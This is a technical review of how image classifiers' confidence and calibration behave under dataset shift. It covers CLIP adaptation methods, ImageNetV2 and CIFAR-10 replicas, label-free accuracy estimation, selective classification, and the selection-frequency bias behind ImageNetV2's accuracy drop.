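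Tu and colleagues then fitted a temperature for each model on half of the original test set. After this, the zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than the other networks on both the original and the shifted images. It therefore seems that much of their miscalibration is a general over- or underconfidence that a single temperature can correct, and that their accuracy at a given confidence changes relatively little on the shifted images. CLIP models with further training on ImageNet were more accurate but had higher calibration error on every test set.

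More recent measurements show how much the result depends on the way a model computes its confidence. In *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied test-time adaptation, which uses the unlabeled test images to adjust a model during testing. They applied five such methods to two CLIP models, one built on a vision transformer and the other on a ResNet. They also tested a correction for images on which adaptation makes the model more certain. For each of these images, it raises the temperature until the entropy of the model's probabilities returns to what it was without adaptation. In the table, the ECE columns and the raw gap come from their results for the vision transformer on the original ImageNet test set and ImageNetV2. All figures are in percentage points.

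| Version of CLIP | Raw gap | ECE, original set | ECE, ImageNetV2 | Rise in ECE | Rise in ECE after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 5.88 | 1.96 | 3.14 | 1.18 | – |
| TPT | 6.16 | 9.64 | 11.58 | 1.94 | 0.99 |
| TPS | 6.17 | 23.64 | 28.50 | 4.86 | 2.46 |
| TDA | 7.14 | 6.12 | 15.09 | 8.97 | 1.98 |
| DPE | 6.39 | 16.21 | 22.43 | 6.22 | 3.32 |
| DLAE | 6.18 | 15.68 | 21.70 | 6.02 | 3.23 |

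All six versions lose about 6 or 7 points of accuracy, but their calibration changes by very different amounts. If DPE is overconfident in every bin, as its large ECE suggests, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is 87.8% on the original images and 87.6% on the new ones. Because its confidence hardly falls, a comparison at equal confidence should still show nearly the whole accuracy gap. For unadapted CLIP, the same reasoning gives a gap of only 1.2 points at equal confidence, 80% smaller than its full accuracy gap.

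The correction changes no predicted labels, so DPE makes the same mistakes with and without it, and its accuracy drops by 6.39 points either way. But with the correction, its ECE rises by 3.3 points instead of 6.2. The relation between confidence and accuracy can therefore shift by different amounts in real classifiers that make identical errors.

These estimates are rough. If unadapted CLIP was underconfident by 1.96 points on the original images and overconfident by 3.14 on the new ones, its curve moved by 5.1 points, not 1.2. The corrected versions also have fairly low ECEs, so the same uncertainty applies to them. Some adaptation methods also store information from the test images they have already processed, so they don't apply exactly the same classifier to both sets.

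Adapting CLIP does not always make its calibration worse. *M-PFT* (2026) reports that a standard form of prompt tuning, which adjusts CLIP's text input by training, lowered the average ECE across ImageNetV2 and three stronger shifts from 3.92 to 3.00 points. The paper's own method lowered it to 2.03.

### Replicas of CIFAR-10

The evidence on CIFAR-10.1 is less direct. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) used probability cutoffs to give each image a set of plausible labels instead of one. It fitted the cutoffs on the original data so that 80% of the sets would contain the right label, but only 66% did on CIFAR-10.1 and 64% on CIFAR-10.2. We can't tell from these percentages how far the calibration curve moved, because a larger share of low-confidence images would lower them even if the curve stayed the same.

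A classifier can be well calibrated on a replica of the CIFAR-10 test set. *Density-Softmax* (2023) reports an ECE of 0.01, or one percentage point, on CIFAR-10.1 for a method designed to improve uncertainty estimates under distribution shift.

### Stronger shifts

The classic evidence that confidence can become unreliable under shift comes from altered images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019) tested ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet under 80 combinations of corruption type (such as noise or blur) and strength. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the corruptions got stronger. With temperature scaling, the ECE stayed low for mild corruptions but rose sharply for strong ones. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, worked better for strong corruptions.

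Some changes to images have fairly little effect on what a given level of confidence means. In *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (2024), a small ResNet's ECE rose from 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 to 3.4 at the strongest of five brightness changes. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) describes a related test in which researchers made 1,000 ImageNet pictures up to 50% darker or brighter. A calibration measure that compares outcomes with predictions only among similar predictions hardly changed, though another measure, which also depends on how common each kind of prediction is, changed a lot. The first is closer to what the matched gap measures, so changing the brightness altered the mix of predictions but left their meaning much the same.

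ImageNet-A is a much harder test, made up of about 7,500 photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. That network's accuracy is therefore zero at every level of confidence, and matching by confidence could not remove any of the accuracy gap with the original set. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) found that larger ResNets also scored below 10%, with or without an added component for estimating uncertainty.

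These networks' average confidence was only 34 to 42%, lower than the best-known examples from ImageNet-A suggest, in which a ResNet is wrong with 99% confidence. They gave fewer than 5% of the images a wrong label with more than 95% confidence. Although confidence had fallen a long way, accuracy had fallen further, so the networks were still overconfident by more than 20 points on average.

Jiang and colleagues measured an ECE of 8.3 points on ImageNet-A for the transformer version of zero-shot CLIP, which was not used to select the images. The newer networks that Hekler and colleagues tested also kept a fairly stable ECE there, although most of them moved from underconfidence towards overconfidence. Fitting a temperature on the original images worsened ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-A.

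The difference between kinds of model is even larger on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings of ImageNet classes. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports ECEs above 55 points for uncorrected networks trained on ImageNet photographs. The transformer version of CLIP that Jiang and colleagues tested had an ECE of only 4.9 points, although it labeled just 46% of the drawings correctly. So a model can lose a lot of accuracy without being poorly calibrated. CLIP learned from a much wider range of pictures, which may be why its confidence remained informative on drawings.

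A given level of confidence can also change meaning for broadly trained models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large pretrained models on satellite images with artificial cloud cover. Under heavy cloud, the average calibration error was 40 points for models trained on satellite data and 24 for general-purpose ones, and a temperature fitted on clear images reduced neither. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) found a more extreme case with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about pictures. When he severely darkened 100 food photographs and added noise, its accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The average probability it gave to the words of its answers fell by only 5.7 points, so a comparison at equal confidence would still show almost all of the accuracy loss.

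### How favorable a case is ImageNetV2?

For many networks, a confidence of 80% means nearly the same on ImageNetV2 as on the original test set. ImageNetV2 is a fairly favorable case for using confidence, because it contains ordinary photographs of the same classes from much the same source, and none were chosen to mislead a classifier. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, the ECE of the unadapted transformer version of CLIP was 3.1 points on ImageNetV2 and higher on the three stronger shifts, at 3.5 on artistic renditions, 4.9 on sketches and 8.3 on ImageNet-A.

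Even so, a few points can be a substantial part of the loss. If a curve moves down by 3 points on a network that loses 8 points of accuracy, more than a third of the loss comes without a corresponding fall in confidence. Correcting for this involves a trade-off. In tests on eight other image tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that adding a small number of unrelated pictures when fitting the temperature improved calibration under natural shifts, but improving it there often worsened it on the original kind of data. We should expect this if the two curves differ, since a temperature that brings one closer to the diagonal can move the other away.

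## Can confidence foresee the lost accuracy or help avoid the errors?

Confidence has two practical uses that also test how much of the accuracy drop it detects. People can use it to predict a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled images. They can also let the classifier decline to answer when its confidence is low, and have a person look at those images instead. Both uses work fairly well on ImageNetV2. But predicting the loss doesn't prevent it, and declining images avoids errors only because the classifier answers for fewer images. Neither result supports the stronger claim that the classifiers lost little accuracy in the first place.

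### Predicting accuracy without labels

If a classifier is calibrated on the new images, its accuracy there equals its average confidence, $C_{\text{new}}$. Average confidence is therefore the simplest prediction of accuracy, but it is usually too high because many networks are overconfident. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) proposed the difference of confidences, which assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as average confidence does. This prediction is correct even for an overconfident network, as long as the network is equally overconfident on both test sets.

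Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC). It uses the labeled original images to find a threshold $t$ such that the share of predictions with confidence below $t$ equals the error rate. The predicted accuracy is the share of new images with confidence of at least $t$. With $A_{\text{old}}$ for accuracy on the original set, the three predictions are

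$$\text{Average confidence:}\quad \hat{A}_{\text{new}} = C_{\text{new}}$$

$$\text{Difference of confidences:}\quad \hat{A}_{\text{new}} = A_{\text{old}} - (C_{\text{old}} - C_{\text{new}})$$

$$\text{ATC:}\quad \hat{A}_{\text{new}} = P_{\text{new}}(\hat{p} \ge t), \quad \text{where } P_{\text{old}}(\hat{p} < t) = 1 - A_{\text{old}}.$$

Suppose a classifier labels ten original and ten new images with these confidences.

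| Test set | Confidences | Average | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.85 | 8 of 10 |
| New | 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.82, 0.76, 0.64, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.80 | unknown |

Average confidence predicts 80% accuracy on the new images. The difference of confidences predicts 75%, because average confidence fell by 5 points from the original set, where accuracy was 80%. For ATC, two of the original predictions must lie below the threshold to match the 20% error rate, so a threshold of 0.70 works. Three of the new predictions lie below 0.70, so ATC predicts 70%.

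ATC assumes that the number of errors above the threshold equals the number of correct answers below it. It chooses the threshold to make these numbers equal on the original images, but they may not be equal on the new ones. Garg and colleagues also tried ranking predictions by entropy instead of confidence, which usually gave somewhat better estimates.

### Agreement between models

The agreement between two networks is the share of images to which they give the same label, right or wrong, so measuring it requires no correct labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, measured it for many pairs of networks on original and shifted test sets. On the probit scale, a pair's agreement on the shifted set is often a linear function of its agreement on the original set. For neural networks, this line has nearly the same slope and intercept as the line relating shifted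 accuracy to original accuracy.

Anyone with several networks can therefore fit the line to how often the networks agree and use it to predict accuracy. On ImageNetV2, Baek and colleagues found a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274 for agreement, compared with 0.946 and −0.309 for accuracy. For a network that scores 80% on the original images, the agreement line gives 70.7% on the new ones and the accuracy line gives 68.7%. Agreement thus predicts about 9 points of the roughly 11-point loss.

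Unlike the confidence methods, this method includes a way to check whether its prediction is reliable. If the agreement figures don't fall on a line, the accuracy figures probably don't either, and the prediction is unreliable. On tissue slides from an unfamiliar hospital, for example, the linear relationship was weak for both agreement and accuracy.

### How large the errors are

Baek and colleagues compared the methods on the replication test sets, using 50 published networks for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 networks for each CIFAR-10 replica. The table gives the average error of the predicted accuracy, in percentage points. "Plain agreement" uses the agreement on the new images as the predicted accuracy, and "agreement line" is the more refined of two versions of the paper's own method.

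| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 4.51 | 8.23 | 66.2 |
| Difference of confidences | 3.87 | 7.64 | 11.50 |
| ATC | 1.21 | 4.35 | 1.14 |
| Plain agreement | 5.98 | 5.42 | 6.70 |
| Agreement line | 1.11 | 3.93 | 2.06 |

The error of 66 points for average confidence on ImageNetV2 is far from other published results and may come from a mistake in computing the probabilities. If nearly all the confidences were close to zero, the error of average confidence would equal the networks' accuracy, and the error of the difference of confidences would equal the whole raw gap. The errors of 66 and 11.5 points fit this explanation well. For a DenseNet with temperature scaling, Garg and colleagues found errors of only about 6 points for both methods and 0.8 points for ATC, averaged over the three versions of ImageNetV2 and the much harder ImageNet-Sketch.

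ATC therefore predicts most of the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2, where networks typically lose 11 or 12 points. Its error of about one point is small enough for many purposes, such as deciding whether to use a classifier on a new collection of photographs.

Methods based on the level of confidence do worse, and they tend to underestimate the loss of accuracy. Guillory and colleagues tested 12 networks on six natural shifts, where accuracy fell by 23 points on average. Estimates based on average confidence were off by about 9 points, and those based on the difference of confidences by 7. The error was 5 points for a version that also learned from artificially corrupted images how a fall in confidence relates to a fall in accuracy. Nearly all the confidence-based estimates were too optimistic.

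Newer methods have not clearly improved on ATC for ImageNetV2. ATC was still the best method on that test set in the comparison in *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025), with an error of 0.75 points. ALSA uses the scores before the softmax. It learns reference points from the labeled original images, and each point raises or lowers the estimated chance that a prediction with similar scores is correct. One version had an error of only 0.61 points on CIFAR-10.2, compared with 4.59 for ATC, but was worse than ATC on CIFAR-10.1, at 2.83 against 1.27. A second version, with a different formula for the influence of the reference points, was slightly better than ATC on CIFAR-10.1 (1.22) but had an error of 4.19 on CIFAR-10.2. Without labels, a user couldn't tell which version to trust.

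Research in 2026 has dealt more with cases where the older methods fail. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) computes the difference of confidences separately for each predicted class, so that common classes don't distort the estimates for rare ones. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adds a foundation model as a second source of information, because the tested model's output becomes less reliable under shift.

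### What these errors imply for the matched gap

Garg and colleagues also tested a method that predicts a classifier's accuracy on the new images from its accuracy in each confidence bin on the original images. The method averages the bin accuracies, weighting each bin by its share of the new images. The error of this prediction is the within-bin term, the accuracy drop that remains when confidence is equal.

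On CIFAR-10.1, this error was 5.7 points for a DenseNet and 6.2 for a ResNet, both after temperature scaling. According to the line fitted by Recht and colleagues, a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 loses about 7 points on CIFAR-10.1. If both networks had about that accuracy on CIFAR-10, most of their loss remained at equal confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the finding by Anzaku and colleagues that matching removes 61% of the gap on average.

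Differences in how the two studies grouped predictions may explain part of the difference in their results. Garg and colleagues used ten bins, each 0.1 wide. An accurate CIFAR-10 network gives most images a confidence above 0.9, so predictions at 0.91 and 0.999 share a bin, and any accuracy lost through a shift between those levels is counted as a loss at equal confidence. Anzaku and colleagues matched images by confidence far more closely and left out those without a match, while the reweighting method uses every image. Anzaku and colleagues also trained some of their networks with loss functions that improve calibration, which may have made confidence follow the fall in accuracy more closely.

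ATC did much better than reweighting on the same images, with errors of 2.9 and 3.4 points. It counts the predictions that fall below the threshold, and that count can be a good guide to the size of the accuracy loss even where accuracy at a given confidence has changed.

For the same reason, a small ATC error is not evidence of a small loss at equal confidence. In the earlier two-bin example, the classifier had 80% accuracy on the old set and made 80% of its predictions there with high confidence, so ATC would put its threshold between the bins. On the new set, only 60% of predictions were in the high bin, so ATC would predict 60% accuracy. Actual accuracy was 66.8%, so ATC would be off by 6.8 points, although the loss at equal confidence was only 3.2 points. If accuracy had instead fallen to 60%, ATC's prediction would be exactly right, but the loss at equal confidence would have been 10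 points.

### Why no method works for every shift

All these methods use only the new images and the classifiers' outputs on them. If the correct labels of the new images were different, none of those inputs would change, but the accuracy would. The methods must therefore rely on some assumption about how the images relate to their labels.

Suppose we know everything about the old data, including the labels, and everything about the new data except the labels. Garg and colleagues prove that we can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if our assumptions also determine how likely each label is for each new image. Those probabilities would let us build the best possible classifier, so predicting accuracy is in general as hard as classification itself.

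They illustrate this with two common assumptions. Under covariate shift, the mix of images changes but the probability of each label for a given image stays the same. Under label shift, the mix of classes changes but the mix of images within each class stays the same. An invented example shows how the two assumptions can give different answers for the same images.

Suppose a program calls every animal with pointed ears a cat and every animal with floppy ears a dog. In the old collection, half the animals are cats. 80% of the cats and 40% of the dogs have pointed ears, so the program is right 70% of the time. In the new, unlabeled collection, 72% of the animals have pointed ears, up from 60% in the old one.

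Under label shift, the rise means that 80% of the animals are now cats, and the program's accuracy is 76%. Under covariate shift, two thirds of the animals with pointed ears are still cats and three quarters of those with floppy ears are still dogs, so accuracy is 69%. The unlabeled pictures are the same in both cases, so we can't calculate from them alone whether accuracy went up or down.

ATC's good results on ImageNetV2 thus depend on that test set and the networks tested on it, and they may not carry over to other shifts. Garg and colleagues trained networks to recognize broad categories, each made up of several ImageNet classes, and tested them on classes in those categories that were absent from training. ATC's average errors in estimating a DenseNet's accuracy ranged from 7 to 18 points, and the other methods did worse. In the study by Guillory and colleagues, accuracy was 87 points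 lower on the deliberately difficult ImageNet-A than on the original set, and estimates from both average confidence and the difference of confidences were off by about 47 points.

Guillory and colleagues distinguish between detecting a drop in performance and reducing it, and write that the second problem "remains completely open". Even a good prediction of the drop doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes, but their method could help indirectly by showing which kinds of images lower confidence most, so that researchers can collect more training data of those kinds.

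### Declining to answer

Selective classification reduces the number of mistakes by having the classifier label an image only when its confidence reaches a chosen threshold. Coverage is the share of images it labels, selective accuracy is its accuracy on those images, and selective risk is its error rate on them. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. At 100% coverage, selective risk equals the ordinary error rate, and it usually falls as coverage decreases.

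A threshold of 0.70 gives 80% coverage on the ten original images above. If the two errors have confidences of 0.55 and 0.85, the classifier is right on seven of the eight images it labels, so selective accuracy rises from 80% to 87.5%.

The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the images. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, use two invented stock-market models to explain why ranking differs from calibration. One model is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot help anyone avoid its errors. The other is right only 40% of the time, with a confidence of 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, but an investor who ignores every prediction at 0.4 would never make a mistake.

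Galil and colleagues measured risk-coverage curves for 523 classifiers on the original ImageNet test set. The best, a vision transformer, reached 95% accuracy on the 80% of images where its confidence was highest, and 99% on the top 47%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large network of another design, did not reach 95% at any coverage. A smaller vision transformer with lower overall accuracy stayed above 95% at every coverage below 50%, so it would be the better choice for someone who needs that accuracy and can leave half the images to people.

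Part of this difference comes from how confidence is computed from a network's scores. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, tested 84 ImageNet classifiers with alternatives to the softmax probability. The most successful alternative subtracts the average score for the image from all its scores, divides by a measure of their overall size, and uses the largest result as the confidence. This doesn't change any predicted label. With this confidence, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached 98% accuracy at 55% coverage, close to the best vision transformer's 62%.

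After this repair, a classifier's overall accuracy almost completely determined how well it did when it could decline to classify some images. Cattelan and Silva found that the repair also helps under distribution shift. So if a classifier makes many confident mistakes on the new images, the cause may be how it computes confidence rather than how well it recognizes the images.

### The price of regaining the original accuracy

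Cattelan and Silva also tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNetV2, and found that it can regain its original accuracy by declining some of the images. How many a classifier must decline depends on how many of them it would have labeled correctly. If it declines a share $r$ of the new images and would have been right on a fraction $a_d$ of those, accuracy on the rest equals the original accuracy when

$$r = \frac{A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}}}{A_{\text{old}} - a_d}.$$

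In the best case, the classifier would have been wrong on every declined image, so $a_d$ is zero. The table shows the formula's results for BEiT, which lost 7.99 points on ImageNetV2, and ResNet-152, which lost 11.3.

| Accuracy on the declined images | BEiT must decline | ResNet-152 must decline |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (perfect ranking) | 9% | 14% |
| 25% | 13% | 21% |
| 50% | 21% | 40% |

Real networks don't rank their predictions perfectly by confidence, since some of their uncertain predictions are correct. In the matching experiment, leaving out the unmatched images, about 23% of ImageNetV2, brought BEiT's accuracy almost back to the original figure. A confidence threshold could probably remove the errors while leaving out fewer images, because matching can also exclude images on which the network is fairly confident. Restoring BEiT's original accuracy would therefore probably require leaving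 out roughly a tenth to a quarter of the new images.

Restricting the comparison to matched images, where the gap is small, has much the same effect on accuracy as letting BEiT decline the unmatched ones. A user would still have to handle the declined images some other way, and would lose more correct answers than errors, because BEiT labels 57% of the unmatched images correctly.

Better ways of ranking images could let a classifier avoid as many errors while abstaining on fewer images. *Know When to Abstain* (2025), whose test sets include ImageNetV2, bases the decision to abstain on how typical an image is of a model's correct predictions compared with its wrong ones. In its tests with CLIP and EVA, this gave lower error rates than other rules at the same coverage. Temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, helps less reliably. Galil and colleagues found that it improved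 the ranking for most networks, but *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that it improved calibration without bringing selective accuracy closer to that of a perfect ranking.

The same paper finds that this shortfall grows as shifts get stronger, both in simulated data and on tissue slides from another hospital. As accuracy falls further, declining low-confidence images removes a smaller share of the errors.

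Regaining the original accuracy is also a lenient standard, because the classifier can decline new images but not old ones. A fairer comparison has it answer the same share of each set. If the two-bin classifier answers only when its confidence is high, it is right on 90% of the old images it answers and 88% of the new ones, but it answers 80% of the old set and only 60% of the new. To answer 80% of the new images, it would have to include half of its low-confidence predictions, which would lower its accuracy on the new images it answers to 74.75%. The gap at equal coverage is therefore 15.25 points, larger than the raw gap of 13.2.

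## Did the way the new images were chosen create the drop?

People's judgments of the images can show whether ImageNetV2 is a harder test than the original, which a classifier's own output can't. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) had 40 people judge each image. They found that the new images show their classes less clearly than the old ones, although Recht and colleagues had tried to match the two sets on this. In Engstrom and colleagues' main estimate, this difference accounts for 8.1 points of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6 points.

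The difference arose because Recht and colleagues chose the new images with a noisy measurement and then used the same measurement to check the result. Correcting for this noise weakens the claim that classifiers would lose 11 to 14 points on a faithful replica of ImageNet. But the classifiers still make the same errors and remain sensitive to images that people find less clear.

### Lucky readings

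Recht and colleagues matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of workers who accept that an image shows its class. They used about ten workers per image, which gives only a rough estimate. If 60% of all workers would select an image, there is about a one in six chance that at least eight out of ten will select it. Engstrom and colleagues therefore distinguish an image's true selection frequency, $s$, from the estimate based on a few workers, $\hat{s}$.

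Errors in the readings balance out over repeated readings of one picture, but not across pictures chosen for their readings. The Flickr candidates were raw search results, and many were poor examples of their class. Candidates with a reading of 0.8 therefore include many mediocre pictures whose reading was too high and few excellent ones whose reading was too low. The original images had already passed ImageNet's own screening, so for them a reading of 0.8 is more often too low. Among pictures with the same reading, those from ImageNet are therefore clearer on average than those from Flickr.

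Bayes' rule expresses this as

$$p(s \mid \hat{s}) = \frac{p(s)\,p(\hat{s} \mid s)}{p(\hat{s})}.$$

The noise term $p(\hat{s} \mid s)$ is the same for both sources, but $p(s)$, which describes how common each true frequency is in a source, differs between them. It shifts the likely true frequency of an image toward the frequencies typical of its source, an effect called regression to the mean.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with coins. One jar holds trick coins that always land heads, and another holds ordinary coins. We toss each ordinary coin ten times and keep those that land heads every time, about one in a thousand. Only new tosses can distinguish the coins we kept from the trick coins, because about half of the new tosses of the kept coins will come up tails.

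The same problem affected the check on ImageNetV2, where the two sets looked well matched because their average readings were nearly the same. The new images had been selected partly on those readings, while the old images had been selected without them.

Engstrom and colleagues also considered whether the width of the five bands that Recht and colleagues used for matching could cause bias. In the lowest band, for instance, ImageNet images might cluster near 0.15 and Flickr images near 0.1. Engstrom and colleagues judged this effect small on average because the two sets had very similar average readings.

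### A simple model of the bias

A deliberately simple model shows how the bias depends on the number of workers. In this model, the true selection frequencies of the Flickr candidates follow a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and whose shape is set by two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The frequencies of the ImageNet images follow a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha + 1$ and $\beta$, so they are higher on average. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 2, the average frequency is 50% for the Flickr candidates and 60% for the ImageNet images.

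Each candidate gets $n$ readings and enters the new test set with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{p_{\text{ImageNet}}(\hat{s})}{p_{\text{Flickr}}(\hat{s})}.$$

This rule favors readings that are more common in ImageNet than on Flickr. If the readings were exact, it would reproduce the ImageNet distribution, and a candidate's chance of acceptance would be proportional to $s$. A picture that 80% of workers would select would then be four times as likely to be accepted as one that 20% would select. With noisy readings, the chance is proportional to $ns + \alpha$ instead. For ten workers and $\alpha = 2$, the weights are 10 and 4, so the clearer picture is only 2.5 times as likely to be accepted.

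Engstrom and colleagues show that the resulting test set is a mixture of the intended distribution and the unfiltered Flickr pool:

$$p_{\text{new}}(s) = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}}(s) + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}(s).$$

With ten workers ($n = 10$) and $\alpha = \beta = 2$, the weight on the intended distribution is 10/14, or 71%. The other 29% of the new set is distributed as if nobody had filtered it, and the average true selection frequency is 57% instead of 60%. Five workers would lower the weight to 56% and forty would raise it to 91%, but any finite number would leave it below 100%.

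Engstrom and colleagues chose the curves for convenience, so the 71% is not an estimate for ImageNetV2. But they could test two of the model's predictions. New readings should show lower selection frequencies for the new images than for the old ones, and a replica built with fewer workers should be harder for classifiers.

### Forty new readings per image

To test the first prediction, Engstrom and colleagues collected new readings for all of ImageNetV2 and part of the original test set, using the same kind of task as in the earlier study. Each grid of 48 images contained 10 original images, 10 from ImageNetV2, 22 other Flickr pictures of the class and 6 control images from other classes. Forty workers saw each grid without being told which set each image came from.

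| Measurement | Original test set | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues, about 10 workers per image | 71% | 73% |
| Engstrom and colleagues, 40 workers per image | 85.2% | 80.7% |

The new images went from 2 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. The 95% confidence intervals for the new averages are only ±0.1 points, so chance cannot explain the reversal.

Both averages are higher than before, which suggests that the two groups of workers behaved differently. Engstrom and colleagues paid more and accepted only workers who had at least 95% of their previous tasks approved. They cite an earlier experiment in which 34% of workers without this qualification failed an attention test, compared with 3% of those with it. Their grids also held more good examples of the class. They showed the images in random order and prevented anyone from judging the same image twice.

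These changes applied equally to old and new images, since both appeared in the same grids. Discarding the work of careless participants changed the difference between the sets only from 4.5 to 4.6 points. The reversal is therefore unlikely to come from a better workforce alone, but the original data provide a cleaner test.

### Evidence in the original data

Engstrom and colleagues reanalyzed the data that Recht and colleagues had collected, so the pay, workers and grids were the same. They first repeated the matching with fewer workers per image. The accuracy gap between the original images and the resulting replica was about 14 points with five workers per image and 12 with ten, and it was still shrinking as the number of workers approached ten.

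Next, they selected a replica using five readings per image and set the other readings aside. On the readings used for selection, the replica's average matched the original test set's, at 0.71. As in the coin experiment, the average was lower on the readings set aside, at 0.69.

In a third test, they took four of the remaining readings per image and kept only the candidates that at least two of the four workers had selected. They then matched this better pool to ImageNet with the same five readings as before. The resulting replica had almost the same average reading as the one from the full pool, but classifiers were about 3 points more accurate on it. If equal readings meant equally clear images, the quality of the pool should not have affected accuracy.

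Together, these tests are strong evidence that the bias affected ImageNetV2, but weaker evidence of its size. The 2-point difference between the two kinds of reading is smaller than the 4.5 points in the new measurement. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the average difference doesn't determine the effect on accuracy. If half the workers had selected nothing, the average difference would be half as large, but the images and the required correction would be the same.

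They also compare how quickly the gap shrinks as matching uses more workers. In the original data, the gap is 20.8 points for the unfiltered Flickr pool, 14.0 after matching with five workers and 12.2 with ten. These reductions are about twice those they got by reweighting ImageNetV2 with the new readings. If the whole correction were also about twice as large, roughly 4 or 5 points of the 20.8 would remain. This is an extrapolation, and the researchers conclude only that the original data don't rule out a remaining gap of about 4 points.

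### Three estimates of what remains

To estimate the effect on accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues imagine a version of ImageNetV2 in which each true selection frequency is as common as it is in the original test set. If a classifier's accuracy on new images with true frequency $s$ is $g(s)$, its accuracy on this adjusted test set is

$$A_{\text{adj}} = \int_0^1 g(s)\,p_{\text{old}}(s)\,ds.$$

The raw gap then has two parts:

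$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{\left(A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{adj}}\right)}_{\text{remaining gap}} + \underbrace{\left(A_{\text{adj}} - A_{\text{new}}\right)}_{\text{selection gap}}.$$

Nobody can observe $s$, so the researchers dealt with this in three ways, using the new readings and the accuracies of more than 100 published networks.

**Direct reweighting** treats the readings as the true frequencies. It computes a network's accuracy on the new images that 40 out of 40 workers selected, then on those that 39 selected, and so on, and weights each accuracy by the share of original images with that reading. This leaves an average gap of 5.7 points. The method requires the fewest assumptions, but it repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale, because even a reading from 40 workers is noisy. New images are still somewhat less clear than original images with the same reading,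 so the 5.7-point gap is probably too large.

**The jackknife**, a standard statistical correction, estimates the bias that noise still causes. The researchers leave out one worker at a time, recompute the adjusted accuracy with the other 39 readings per image, and average the changes. If the bias is proportional to $1/n$, multiplying this average by 39 gives the bias that remains with 40 readings. Correcting for it reduces the gap by 1.1 points, to 4.6. That correction corresponds to an average change of only about 0.03 points per omitted worker, so the method depends on measuring very small changes reliably.

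**The parametric model** tries to reconstruct the true frequencies:

1. Assume that the true frequencies in each test set follow a blend of three beta distributions, and that the number of workers who select an image with true frequency $s$ varies like the number of heads in 40 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $s$.
2. Find the blend that makes the observed readings most likely.
3. Assume that accuracy changes smoothly with $s$, and find the smooth curve $g(s)$ that best reproduces the network's observed accuracy at each reading once the noise is included.
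4. Put both results into the integral above.

This leaves 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the original accuracy drop of 11.7 ± 1.0 points. The results were similar with fewer workers per image and with more than four times as many parameters in the model.

| Method | Readings per image | Remaining gap (points) | Share of the drop removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 11.7 | – |
| Direct reweighting | 5 | 8.5 | 27% |
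| Direct reweighting | 10 | 7.3 | 38% |
| Direct reweighting | 40 | 5.7 | 51% |
| Jackknife | 40 | 4.6 | 61% |
| Parametric model | 40 | 3.6 | 69% |

The gap falls steadily with more readings, as the noise argument predicts. Going from five readings to ten lowers $1/n$ by 0.1 and the gap by 1.2 points, while going from ten to forty lowers $1/n$ by 0.075 but the gap by 1.6 points. The bias therefore doesn't shrink in proportion to $1/n$, which suggests that the jackknife corrects too little. Engstrom and colleagues also think it probably underestimates the correction.

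All three estimates use the same 40 readings, so they do not independently confirm one another. The 3.6 estimate also depends on the assumed shapes of the curves. Still, the simplest method removes half of the drop, and its known bias tends to make it remove too little.

Even the parametric model may correct too little, because of two further effects. Some workers select more images than others regardless of the picture, which adds noise that the coin-toss assumption leaves out. The standards workers apply may also have changed between the two projects, and the new images only had to satisfy the later workers, whereas the original images satisfied both groups. Engstrom and colleagues could not measure either effect.

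### The slope after correction

The correction also affects an argument about overfitting. Before it, each additional point of accuracy on the original test set came with 1.13 ± 0.05 points on ImageNetV2 for the networks in this study. Recht and colleagues had taken a slope above 1 as evidence that researchers had not merely fitted their designs to the old images. After the correction, the slope is 1.01 ± 0.09, which is indistinguishable from 1.

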